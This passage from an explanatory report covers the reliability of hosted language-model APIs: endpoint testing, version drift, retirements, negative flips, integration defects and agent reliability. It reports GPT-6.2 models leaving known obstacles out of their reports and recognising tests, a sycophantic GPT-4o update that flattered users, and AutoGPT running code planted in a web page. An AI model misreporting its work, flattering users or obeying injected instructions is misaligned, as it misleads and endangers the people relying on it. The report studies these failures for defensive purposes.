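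Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the customer's question into a statistical test. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the endpoint (the address through which a host offers a model) and from a trusted copy of the model. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test then computes

D = (average similarity within the trusted sample) + (average similarity within the endpoint's sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples).

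If both samples come from the same model, D should be close to zero. If answers within each sample agree at 20 positions on average but answers from different samples agree at only 14, D is 20 + 20 − (2 × 14) = 12. The tester works out how large D could be by chance and flags the endpoint if the measured value is larger.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected quantized or watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4% across the cases, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company recognise its model's text. The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

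In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models, and flagged 11 as differing from Meta's version. Each test cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every time, and one of them differed from Meta's version about as much as a different model did. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

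A different sampling setting can cause a failed test, so a failure does not prove fraud or even poor quality. On coding problems, the measured difference was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, used the same test and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" differed from the official model on two benchmarks. It warns that a pass applies only to the samples tested and does not certify the service.

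A dishonest host could also recognise repeated prompts and answer them with the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) avoids this by sending each prompt to the endpoint only once and comparing the reply with many from a local copy of that model.

A host could also replace only some answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm, addresses this case and allows for differences between honest hosts. It uses a local copy of the model to score how surprising each answer is:

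z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

An unusual temperature makes the whole batch of answers more or less surprising, so the method first finds the temperature that brings the scores closest to zero overall. It then counts answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with what honest configurations produce. With 200 requests, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Adapted versions of the two earlier tests never detected 10% substitution in the short-answer settings where TokenRhythm tried them.

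However, *API-TAIL* never detected 10% substitution, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. The method also needs the model's weights, so it cannot be used on closed models such as Claude. Customers of closed models can only compare an endpoint with the supplier's official service or with answers collected earlier.

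Neither comparison would have helped much to detect Anthropic's routing error in early August 2025. The error affected 0.8% of requests, so a sample of 200 would have contained one or two bad answers on average. The official service had the same bug, so it would have been an unreliable reference.

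## Model APIs that change after an application is built

The serving bugs in the previous section were accidental, but suppliers also change their models on purpose. These changes can make an application behave differently even when its code stays the same.

### What the contract fixes

Suppose a shop sends each customer message to a language model through an API and asks for one of three labels: "refund", "delivery" or "other". The supplier's documents set the format of requests and replies, the price per token and the terms of service. If the price doubles or the API rejects a valid request, the shop can point to a written promise. But the documents don't specify whether the model should label "My parcel came broken, what now?" as "refund" or "delivery".

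*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examined the terms and documentation of five suppliers and one host in October 2026. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same or that the company would announce changes, and every contract let the company change or discontinue the service. Google, for example, may discontinue any API at any time without liability. OpenAI's customers may end the contract if the company materially reduces what the service can do. The shop may therefore end its contract, but it cannot require the supplier to keep providing the old labels.

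### What a snapshot promises

An application requests a model by name. Some names are aliases, which the supplier redirects to newer versions. Others identify snapshots, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, which are meant to stay fixed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that the name "deepseek-chat" had pointed to ten documented releases in nineteen months. All nine suppliers in the paper's sample offered versioned names, but only five documented names that a customer could pin, and two published a list of the snapshots behind their aliases.

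A model's name does not reliably show whether the model behind it can change. Anthropic's newer names contain no date but refer to fixed models. Google's "gemini-3.7-flash" looks like a fixed version, but since 8 October 2026 Google has answered requests for it with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Even a true snapshot mainly fixes the weights. Facchini found that Anthropic made the firmest promise of stability, but that promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. OpenAI warns in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter a model's output. In July 2026 Anthropic brought back Fable 5 with the same weights but a new safety filter, which might block a request that the old one allowed.

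Facchini calls this kind of change version drift, in which the supplier runs the same model differently. In product drift, the name leads to a different model or to none. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), most detection methods look for a substituted model. The paper instead examines whether a snapshot still has the configuration that somebody tested last month.

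Customers have little means of checking which model an API is running. Abraham and Bucknall found no supplier that let outsiders verify that the model behind its API was the one described in the supplier's safety report. The hosting company Replicate comes closest, because it labels each deployment with a hash, a code computed from the deployment's contents, which lets a customer request exactly the same version later. The customer still has to trust Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies.

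### Retirement

Pinning works only while the supplier keeps the snapshot running. OpenAI lists each model as active, deprecated (it still works but has a shutdown date) or shut down. The company promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, while preview models may get only two weeks. It reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. Facchini compared such promises with what happened to particular models:

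| Company | Stated minimum notice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Fable 5.1: no retirement before September 2027 |
| Google | None for stable versions | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 3.5 months |
| Together AI (host) | 2 to 3 weeks | DeepSeek V3.1: only the removal date is on record |

On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. It did not explain why it gave only three months' notice. It kept its promise on notice for GPT-5, giving customers exactly six months. The schedule for the same model can also differ between products. According to OpenAI's *Model release notes*, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 15 days after the announcement, but developers can use it through the API until January 2027.

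### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) provided early evidence of changing behaviour by giving the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-4. In their best-known result, cited in *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026), accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%.

Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the study had measured a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. The study's first version tested the models only on prime numbers. The March model nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June model nearly always that it was not, so the change in scores mostly reflected a new default guess. The figures of 84% and 51% come from a revised version that also included non-primes. In a coding test, the June model had begun to put formatting marks around its code. The test ran each reply unedited, so the marks caused working code to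 be counted as a failure.

The objection is sound, but it doesn't help an integrator much, because a program that ran the replies directly would have broken in June, however good the code between the marks. The study provides less evidence about silent drift. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that it compared two versions that OpenAI openly distinguished.

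In a case study on detecting toxic comments, *(why) is my prompt getting worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024) found that model updates could reduce performance and affect the choice of prompt. Programmers normally guard against such problems with regression tests, which rerun old cases after every change. Ma and colleagues argue that these tests need a different design for language models because correctness is hard to define, replies vary, and small changes in a prompt's wording can alter the result.

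### Changes under an unchanged name

Chauvin and colleagues found a cheap way to watch for drift. Every hour they sent the letter "x" to an endpoint and asked for a single token, together with the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These values fluctuate slightly because of rounding, so the method compares averages over two neighbouring periods of 24 readings:

S = average over all tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|.

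An S of 1 means the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The researchers recorded a change only when S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

They monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost 14 cents, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues described earlier. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through the OpenRouter gateway return the probabilities the method needs. The method also does not show whether a change made the answers worse, and its strict threshold means small changes go undetected.

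Facchini tested for consequences by asking models to act as investors. The start-up pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. The snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 received 5,400 requests in September 2025 and the same 5,400 a year later. It gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. The nine effects of name and university differed as a group between the two years (p = 0.005), although no single effect passed the strictest test. A repeat five weeks after the second round showed no detectable difference from that round.

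This is moderate evidence that the snapshot's behaviour drifted. It does not show the cause, and the 2025 records lack the model name that the API returned. Smaller observations provide even weaker evidence. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next day, and suggests an unannounced infrastructure change. Ordinary randomness could explain a single failure equally well.

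### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o to all ChatGPT users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, so this was another case of the entanglement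 that Sculley and colleagues describe.

The new version did well in automated tests of mathematics, coding and chat, and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried it while others kept the old version. But OpenAI's A/B tests also count thumbs-up clicks, so this check probably shared the bias of the new training signal. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and no launch test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

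By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions it gives the model) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat faults in behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the A/B results are good. It added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to expert testers and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future, along with their known limitations.

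The rollback was quick because OpenAI controlled the whole service and still had the old version. Chatbot users cannot protect themselves by pinning a snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven suppliers with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which snapshot its chatbot was running.

### Counting the cases that an update breaks

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Suppose the shop has 1,000 messages with labels that its staff have checked. The old model labels 900 correctly and the new one 920:

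| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The update fixes 60 messages and breaks 40. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of formerly correct cases that are wrong after an update, which here is 40/900, or 4.4%. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the measure for image classifiers, divides by all cases, which gives 40/1,000, or 4.0%. Anyone comparing published rates has to check which denominator each one uses.

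McNemar's test estimates whether the gain in accuracy could be luck. It ignores the 900 messages on which both models are right or both are wrong. If the models were equally accurate, each of the other 100 would be as likely to be a fix as a new error. The test computes

(60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4.0.

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 4.6% of the time (p ≈ 0.046), just under the usual 5% threshold. An exact test, which treats each changed message as a coin toss, gives 5.7%, so the evidence for an improvement is borderline.

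A very different update could produce the same two accuracy scores. If the new model had fixed 30 messages and broken 10, it would also have got 920 right, but the statistic would be 10 and p about 0.002. These scores are consistent with anything from 0 to 80 new errors. The test also treats all errors alike. If the 40 broken messages were all refund requests that staff no longer read, the shop might reasonably reject the update even though it is better on average.

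Retraining alone can cause negative flips. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images.

Language models show the same pattern on a larger scale. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compares human ratings of how well a passage answers a search query with ratings from successive models. With one fixed prompt, moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini changed 28.0% of all ratings from right to wrong, roughly half of those the older model had got right. Moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash did so for 2.3%. With a second prompt that split the task into several questions, GPT-5 mini agreed with people more often than GPT-4o mini did, but 11.5% of the ratings still went from right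 to wrong.

Some negative flips are random variation between runs. Cacioli therefore asked small open models 2,000 exam questions, repeating each question ten times. Average accuracy rose from 44.9% with Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% with Qwen 3. Accuracy reliably improved on 15.3% of the questions and reliably fell on 12.7%. In a similar comparison of two Llama versions, a single run per question missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it showed were noise.

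A new model version can also break a program even when its answer is correct. In the small manual trial reported in *Test Before You Deploy*, some Claude versions added explanations when the prompt asked for code only, and one wrote JavaScript instead of Python.

### Defences and what they cost

Pinning a snapshot takes one line of configuration and prevents most product drift, but it also keeps the old model's weaknesses and postpones migration. An integrator who waits until GPT-4.1 shuts down will have to adapt to a much newer model all at once, because OpenAI's suggested replacement belongs to the GPT-6 family. An integrator can avoid forced retirement by running a model with open weights on its own machines, but must itself pay for the hardware and find bugs in the serving stack.

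A prompt regression suite is a fixed set of requests that the integrator reruns before changing the model or the prompt. The suite can check format exactly. For the labels, the shop might run each message several times and require at least 90% accuracy overall and no errors on a short list of critical messages. *Test Before You Deploy* similarly proposes writing down what the application requires of the model and grouping the tests by risk.

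Collecting and labelling good test cases is the main expense. If an update breaks 4.4% of the formerly correct messages, a random sample of 50 of them has a 90% chance of including at least one broken message. If it breaks only 0.5%, the chance falls to 22%. Rare cases with serious consequences therefore need to be added to the suite deliberately. Integrators should also keep the cases in their own files, because test tools can be retired too. OpenAI, for example, set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its Evals service.

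In a parallel run, the old model keeps serving customers while the new one receives copies of the same requests. This tests the new model on the application's real traffic, including requests that nobody thought to put in the test suite. OpenAI recommends comparing outputs, speed and cost on representative requests before switching. Running both models roughly doubles the model bill for the copied requests, and somebody has to judge the disagreements. That is manageable for the shop's labels, since staff need to read only the messages on which the two models differ, but with free text almost every pair of replies will differ. The copied requests must also not trigger real actions, or the shop might pay a refund twice.

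Suppliers can reduce negative flips during training. Yan and colleagues add a penalty that draws the new model towards the old one, especially where the old one was right:

penalty = sum over examples of (α + β · c) × (distance between the two models' outputs).

Here c is 1 if the old model was right and 0 otherwise, and α and β set the strength of the pull. In one experiment the negative flip rate fell from 6.44% to 2.35% of all cases, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging many models reduced negative flips to 1.70% but needed about 16 times as many weights. *MUSCLE* (2024) applies the idea to language models by training a small add-on that keeps an updated model closer to its predecessor. Cacioli cites a reduction in negative flips of up to 40%.

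Customers of a hosted model can do this only if the supplier lets them train it. From 6 January 2027, even existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs on OpenAI's self-service platform.

Another option is to keep both versions of the model and send risky requests to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this with the 10% of requests that seemed most likely to break under the new version. Only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points on 164 coding problems, or about three problems. The old model also made mistakes that the new one would have avoided. The method stops working once the supplier retires the old version.

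A second supplier protects against long outages and the sudden retirement of a model. It does little to keep behaviour stable, because switching to another company's model is usually a bigger change than an update. The shop would need to maintain a separate prompt and test results for each supplier. Some faults would also remain after a switch. Facchini tested models from five suppliers, and all of them favoured founders from elite universities. For most small applications, a pinned snapshot and a modest regression suite are probably a better use of money.

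### Drift audits

*ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a position paper for a machine learning conference, asks authors who rely on a hosted model to publish a drift-audit package that would make later changes easier to detect. The package would contain a few test requests whose replies should keep certain properties, such as a valid format or a refusal, as well as details of the model and settings and a script to rerun the requests. Integrators could keep the same package privately. Facchini's missing 2025 records show why the package should include the model name that the API returns with each reply.

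Abraham and Bucknall would give suppliers more responsibility. Suppliers would have to run a new safety evaluation after a large shift in a model's abilities or refusals, update the documentation after measurable drift on a fixed set of prompts, and publish a dated entry when they change a component around the model, such as a filter, router or system prompt. Eight of the nine suppliers already keep a changelog, but fewer than half record changes in the behaviour of existing versions.

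The duty to log component changes looks the most practical, because the supplier knows when it has replaced a filter. The other two duties need agreed thresholds, and a supplier could tune its model to the reference prompts while its behaviour on other prompts drifts. Contracts may also hinder outside checks, because six of the nine suppliers have terms that forbid benchmarking or restrict competing uses in ways that could cover benchmarking.

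### Safety fixes and stability

Suppliers have good reasons to keep changing their services. If someone finds a jailbreak that makes a snapshot give dangerous instructions, leaving that snapshot unchanged would keep everyone at risk. Old versions also take up hardware and engineers' time. OpenAI told customers in an email, reproduced in a forum post titled *Deprecation notice*, that it was retiring older models "to improve reliability and simplify model selection".

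Evidence from an integrator's tests applies to the model version the integrator tested. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, but none of the notice periods that Facchini compared is that long. A company could therefore lose access to the audited model a few months after completing the audit.

An urgent safety fix should take priority, because the people it protects may have no connection with the integrator. The supplier can justifiably make the fix without warning, but should still put it on record. It can publish the date and the affected models the same day, even if the law doesn't require it, without giving attackers the details. Haste is much harder to justify when the aim is to improve a model's personality or simplify the list of models. Such changes can go into a new snapshot, with the old one kept available long enough for customers to compare the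 two.

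## Turning model output into program actions

A model snapshot returns only text, even if it never changes. The integrator must write code to prepare the model's input and turn its reply into an action, such as cancelling an order, and that code can fail in its own ways.

### One cancelled order, step by step

Suppose a customer of the shop writes, "Please cancel the kettle I ordered on Monday, but keep the toaster." The kettle is order 48213 and the toaster is order 48231.

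The program first assembles a prompt from the shop's standing instructions, the customer's message, her recent orders and a description of the tools the model may use. A tool is a function in the shop's software, such as one that cancels an order. If the program looks up only her latest order, the prompt may mention the toaster but not the kettle, and the model may pick the toaster.

The model replies with a tool call, which is text that names a function and the values to pass to it. The shop's program decides whether to run the function, so the text alone doesn't cancel anything. The most likely fault at this point is a wrong value, such as 48231.

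Next, the program parses the reply, converting the text into values that code can use. If the model adds a friendly sentence, a strict parser reports an error. A lenient parser that takes the first five-digit number it finds is more dangerous. Given "I will leave 48231 alone and cancel 48213", it returns 48231, the toaster's number, and reports no error.

When a reply is unusable, the program can ask the model again and include the error message. This often fixes a formatting mistake but cannot supply information missing from the prompt. Without a retry limit, the program might keep paying for the same bad answer.

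The program validates the values against the shop's records, checking that the order exists, belongs to this customer and has not left the warehouse. Without the ownership check, one wrong digit could cancel a stranger's order. The toaster order passes all three checks, however, so the program should also ask the customer to confirm. The product name in that request should come from the order database, because the model might write "kettle" next to the toaster's order number.

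The program then runs the function. If the order system cancels the kettle order and refunds the money but its confirmation is lost on the network, the request times out, and a second attempt could issue a second refund. The usual remedy is to attach a unique code to the request so that the order system can detect a repeat and return the first result. This fails if the program creates a new code for each attempt.

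Finally, the model receives the result and writes to the customer. If the result was "awaiting warehouse" and the model writes "Your kettle is cancelled", the kettle may still arrive.

### Defects in 100 applications

Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, looked for faults of this kind in 100 open-source applications, using the versions available on 22 May 2024. Each application combined a language model with a vector database, which finds stored passages similar in meaning to a query so that the program can add them to the prompt. The researchers reviewed more than 3,000 issue reports, confirmed 320 user-reported defects, and then searched every application for similar ones. They found 546 defects, which they sorted into 18 types, and 77 of the applications had more than three types. The table lists ten of the 18 types.

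| Defect | Applications affected |
|---|---|
| Prompt exceeds the length the model accepts | 85 of 100 |
| Program does not check the format of the model's input | 83 of 100 |
| Prompt gives unclear context | 77 of 100 |
| Vector database returns the wrong passages | 45 of 100 |
| Program loses track of the conversation | 44 of 100 |
| Reply contains unnecessary text | 36 of 100 |
| Reply has a format the program cannot use | 26 of 100 |
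| Prompt does not rule out unwanted behaviour | 14 of 100 |
| Program handles errors poorly | 10 of 100 |
| Program does not keep users' data apart | 10 of the 19 that run system commands |

The three most common types all involve the model's input. For example, one application treated scanned PDFs as empty files because its model could not read the scans. Some of the other types involve timing. A chatbot's code relied on the model always being faster than the next step, but the model took 0.82 seconds per file and the next step took 0.66. The program crashed when it tried to read a result that did not exist yet.

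These figures count applications that contain a defect, not requests that fail, and a defect may affect every request or only a rare type of file. Shao and colleagues also define integration failures broadly, counting any fault that would be alleviated by changing how the components interact. They therefore include cases where the model invented facts and a clearer prompt would have made this less likely. Under a stricter definition, some of these would probably count as model failures.

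The study is also more than two years old. One of its examples had a limit of 4,096 tokens, while some current models accept hundreds of times as many, so the figure of 85 is probably the most outdated. A longer limit does not fix a program that lets one user access another's files.

An earlier study by Wan and colleagues, *Are machine learning cloud APIs used correctly?* (2021), offers a partial comparison. It examined 360 open-source systems that used machine learning APIs from Google and Amazon. According to *A Comprehensive Multi-Vocal Empirical Study of ML Cloud Service Misuses* (2025), Wan and colleagues identified eight kinds of misuse that made the systems worse, and some of the eight could occur with any cloud API. Shao and colleagues note that such earlier work mostly covered models that return categories or structured data. A programmer can write code for every label an image classifier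 might return, but not for every sentence a language model might write. The two samples differ too much to show whether language models have made integration defects more common.

More recent work suggests that the problem has persisted beyond the early applications. *LIDL* (2026) presents a tool for locating integration defects and tests it on 146 of them, including faults in prompts and tool calls.

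### Structured output

Many suppliers now offer structured output, which forces a reply to fit a schema, a description of the fields and values the reply may contain. For the kettle, the schema could require an action ("cancel", "return" or "none") and a five-digit order number. A common method is to prevent the sampler from picking any token that could not continue a valid reply. The program still has to check that the reply is complete, because a length limit may cut it off.

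Making a model's output follow a schema prevents many parsing errors. In one application that Shao and colleagues studied, a finance module needed replies in JSON, a common text format for data. The model sometimes used another format, and decoding failed. Other replies were valid JSON but lacked a required field or gave the time in the wrong format. Enforcing a good schema would prevent all these faults.

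But a schema describes only the form of a reply. A reply with the action "cancel" and the order number 48231 fits the schema even though it cancels the wrong order, the one for the toaster. A schema can even cause a false value. If the customer writes only "cancel my order", the model should ask which one, but a schema that requires a five-digit order number leaves it no way to ask. The model can then produce a false order number that the parser accepts without an error, whereas without the schema it might have written a question, which the parser would have rejected.

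The integrator can reduce this risk by adding "unclear" as a permitted action that requires no order number. For each request, the program can also build a schema that lists only the customer's open orders. The model then cannot invent a number or choose a stranger's order, although it can still choose the wrong order from the list, such as the toaster instead of the kettle.

### Why model output is untrusted input

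Programmers should distrust a model's output as they do text from web forms, where a visitor can type commands into a field meant for a name. The model can make mistakes, and its output can carry instructions that an outsider planted in its input (prompt injection).

Suppose the shop's program builds a database command by pasting the order number from the model's output into a line of SQL, the language most databases use. If the value contains more SQL, the database may run that too and delete every order instead of one. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the value separately, so the database treats the value only as data. The program still has to check whose order it is.

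Parameterised queries do not help when the model writes the whole command. Shao and colleagues tested DB-GPT, an application that uses a model to turn questions into complete SQL queries. Of the queries it generated for 1,534 questions, 24% contained syntax errors, and the user saw only a vague error message. Fixed rules, or a second attempt that included the database's error message, could have repaired 26.9% of the faulty queries, which would still leave about 17.5% of all questions without a working query. The database rejects queries with syntax errors, but it will run a valid query that adds up the wrong column.

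The safest approach is to limit what a bad command can do. A program that answers questions about sales needs a database account that can read the sales tables and change nothing. An interpreter should run a model's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to other files or the network. AutoGPT, an early agent, had no such protection. When someone asked it to summarise a web page prepared to trick it, it ran malicious code without any check. It could also read and change every file in its workspace, regardless of owner. Shao and colleagues recommend that the program track which user made each request and give the agent only that user's permissions.

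### Twenty steps in a row

An agent may need many tool calls to finish a task. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and failures at different steps are unrelated, the probability that all of them succeed is

P = pⁿ.

With 99% reliability per step, 20 steps give 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, or 82%. With 95%, they give only 36%. (The composition theorems described earlier limit a system's cost instead of giving its chance of success.)

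Failures at different steps are often related, because one badly formatted record can cause errors at several of them. Suppose a task has 20 steps and each step fails on 1% of tasks. If the same tasks fail at every step, 99% of tasks succeed. If no task fails at more than one step, 80% succeed. Independent failures give 82%, which is close to the worst case. If each step succeeds only 95% of the time, the overall success rate can be anywhere from 0 to 95%.

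Integrators can also overestimate p by testing each step alone, with clean input and a short history. Shao and colleagues describe agents that repeated failed commands or lost earlier facts as the conversation grew. If per-step reliability fell steadily from 99% at the first step to 95% at the twentieth, 54% of 20-step tasks would succeed.

Checking can recover much of the loss. Suppose each step is 95% reliable, a check catches 90% of the errors without false alarms, and the program then tries the step once more. The reliability of each step becomes

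0.95 + (0.05 × 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.993,

and 20 steps succeed 86% of the time instead of 36%. About 70% of the failures that remain are silent, because they come from errors the check missed. If the second attempt succeeds only half the time, since the model tends to repeat its mistake, the result falls to 57%. A retry works best when the program adds new information, such as an error message. It also requires a step that is safe to repeat or undo, which a refund may not be.

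The checker may itself be a language model. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as a judge that chose between two candidates or declared a tie. Three runs gave the same verdict in 76.3% of cases. Three random verdicts would all agree 11.1% of the time, not the 33.3% that the paper gives as the chance level, so the judge was further above chance than the paper suggests. Still, the verdict varied between runs in almost a quarter of cases, and a judge can give the same wrong verdict every time.

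### The same task, five times

Agents also vary from run to run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the same tasks five times each. One set of 165 tasks involved web research and work with files. The other had 26 customer service tasks, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. It left out 24 tasks from the original benchmark in which earlier researchers had found errors. The team set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so much of the remaining variation came from sources such as the rounding differences described earlier.

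If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its consistency on that task is

C = (2p − 1)².

Five successes out of five give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the formula measures only how predictable the result is.

Consistency was low for all the models. An overall score that also covered robustness and the models' confidence in their own work improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on the customer service tasks and almost none on the others. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The newest models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which already have successors. Each benchmark used only one agent design.

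Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random 20% of the time. Many had more trouble with rewording that kept the meaning, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". On the customer service tasks, the newest models broke the fewest rules, and the most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund. A language model judged the violations, so those counts are approximate.

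Average accuracy hides this variation. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of all its runs on 100 tasks. If it always solves the same 80 tasks, it will solve all 80 five times in a row. If it has an independent 80% chance of solving each task on each run, it will solve only about 33 five times in a row. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore separates tasks that an agent solves every time from those it solves sometimes or never. Multiplying an average success rate by itself cannot replace repeated runs because, as *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns, the runs are often not independent.

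*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) also runs each task five times, but first discards failures of the test setup, such as running out of credit. That is fair when comparing agents, but a shop should count such failures too, since its customers will experience them. For financial companies, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before the runs begin and reporting each measure separately, so that a high average cannot make up for a poor record on refunds.

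### Obstacles that an agent leaves out

An agent usually finishes by writing a report, which people or other programs then act on. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced two models that scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the system card describes these as "known obstacles", so the models had not overlooked them.

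An agent fails silently when it leaves part of a task undone and doesn't report an error. Suppose a shop asks an agent to cancel 40 orders for a recalled heater. The orders are listed in two files, and the second file is missing. The agent cancels the 25 orders in the first file and writes, "I have cancelled the affected orders." Another program reads this message and closes the task, and 15 customers receive a dangerous heater.

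OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions. Anyone building the models into another product would have to write and test similar instructions. Tests may also understate the problem, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than its predecessor did.

Instructions still rely on the model to report its own failures, but ordinary code can check much of the work without the model. The program can log every failed tool call and attach the log to the agent's report. It can also count the cancelled orders in the database and keep the task open until there are 40.

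## Assistants built into operating systems

The agent in the previous section could cancel orders only because the shop's programmers had given it a tool for that. An assistant built into an operating system starts with the ability to search a user's files and messages, read the screen and act in other companies' apps.

Phones normally keep apps apart, so a recipe app can't read text messages without permission. That separation also means no single app can handle some requests. To answer "When does Mum's flight land?", a program has to find the flight number in a message, look up the flight on the web and perhaps add the time to a calendar. The operating system can connect those steps because it runs beneath all the apps. For the same reason, one wrong step can affect a user's email, photos or money.

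### What the assistants can reach

Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, a new version of its assistant, in June. Its examples included finding a hotel confirmation number in an old email and adding a recipe to the Notes app after a text about a potluck. Siri AI draws on messages, emails, photos and the contents of the screen. It can also search other companies' apps if their developers connect them to Spotlight, the system's search index. Some of its models run on the device and others on Apple's servers. Apple promises not to store personal data on those servers and invites outside experts to verify this. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* points out that one hybrid cloud arrangement was not yet open to the same inspection, so users largely had to trust Apple that it was secure.

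Apple released Siri AI as a beta in English on 14 September (Apple, 2026) and added five languages on 26 October. *Siri AI Adds Languages* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's notice that the assistant remains unavailable in the EU on iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches. Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), regulators would require it to let any company's assistant read and send messages, make purchases and act in any app. Apple proposed introducing an intermediary called Trusted System Agent over 18 months, and says the European Commission refused. This is Apple's side of the dispute, and it has a commercial interest in keeping rivals out. But the danger it describes, that an attacker could hijack an assistant to steal data, is real and also applies to Siri AI.

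On Android, Google has been replacing its older Assistant with Gemini. Through connected apps, Gemini can read a user's Gmail and Calendar and control lights or heating at home. Android 16, released in 2025, added AppFunctions, which lets apps offer their actions to an assistant. Apple's equivalent is App Intents.

Microsoft took a different approach with Copilot Actions, an agent that operates Windows programs by looking at the screen, clicking, typing and scrolling. It can use software that was not designed for an assistant, but the operating system has less information about what the agent is doing. A call to a function named "delete photo" is easy to recognise as risky, but it is harder to tell whether a click at a certain point on the screen will delete a photo or close a window. Microsoft documented the feature in late 2025 as a preview for volunteer testers, and *Everything announced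 at Microsoft's Windows and Surface event* (Holt, 2026) reports that the company put agentic features at the centre of its presentation that October.

### Apple's news summaries

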